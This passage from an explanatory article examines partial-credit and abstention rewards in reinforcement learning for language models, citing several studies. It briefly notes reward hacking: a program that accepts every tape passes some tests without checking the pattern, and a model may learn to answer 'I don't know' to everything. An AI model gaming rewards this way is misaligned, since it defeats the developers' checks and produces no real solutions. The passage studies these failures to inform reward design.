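| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The factor must be below about 0.77 to favour the policy that is right half the time, below about 0.22 for the policy that is right one time in ten, and below about 0.025 for one that is right one time in a hundred. It therefore has to be smallest on the hardest questions, where partial credit would be most useful. The factor also works only when a group contains a correct answer, because in all-wrong groups GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it.

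*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a failed attempt partial credit based on how closely its code resembles the code in successful attempts from the same group. The credit is capped, and a correct answer gets 1. If every attempt in the group fails, there is no successful code to compare with, so none of them gets credit. This avoids the problem with all-wrong groups, but the model also learns nothing from them.

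### Fading out partial credit

Developers can also use partial credit early in training to get the model started, then remove it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on programming puzzles in a language they invented, so that no model could have seen it before. In one kind of puzzle, the model must write a program that accepts a coloured tape only if the tape contains a certain pattern. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every such puzzle in 128 attempts.

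The model therefore learned nothing from a binary reward. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. A model could get stuck there because a program that accepts every tape passes all the tests in which accepting is correct, without checking for the pattern.

The researchers then took a model trained briefly on partial credit and switched to the binary reward. For about 450 steps it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. A very low success rate can be enough for the model to learn because each step included 768 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, slightly more than half of the steps will include at least one success.

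This is the best evidence here that rewarding wrong answers can lead a model to right ones it could not otherwise reach. But the partial credit came from tests that the program had passed, so it measured working parts of a solution. It is unclear whether credit for a nearly correct number would have the same effect. The developers must also be able to recognise a fully correct answer, or they cannot switch from partial credit to rewarding only fully correct answers.

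### Crediting the steps or the decision not to answer

If a wrong answer is valuable for its useful steps, developers can reward those steps directly. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models consider separately whether a claim was true, false or undecidable. The proof checker Lean tested the proofs in the first two parts, though few subjects have a checker as reliable. Each part's extra reward applied only to the text of that part, while the reward for the final answer applied to the whole response. A valid proof could therefore earn credit even if the final answer was wrong. Average results on six sets of logic problems improved by 1.8% to 6.4% over the strongest alternatives, depending on the model, though some of this gain may come from a final stage that repairs failed proofs.

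Developers can also give some credit for "I don't know", so that a model has an alternative to a plausible falsehood. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and the model again gives 1, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under a binary reward, its best guess earns an expected 0.4, so it should abstain. Under the closeness reward, answering 7 earns an expected 0.73, so it should answer, although 7 is probably wrong. Multiplying the credit for wrong answers by 0.4 lowers the expected reward of the best guess to about 0.48, so the model should abstain again. Developers therefore have to set the credit for abstaining and the credit for wrong answers together.

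Credit for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. A model can answer "I don't know" to every question, and the analysis by Shang and colleagues suggests that this mediocre output could attract the model the same way "nine" does. A model that gets a hard question right in 5% of its attempts would earn ten times as much under a binary reward by always abstaining, but it would then produce no correct answers to learn from. It therefore seems safer to introduce this credit late in training, when the model has stopped improving on the questions it can learn to answer.
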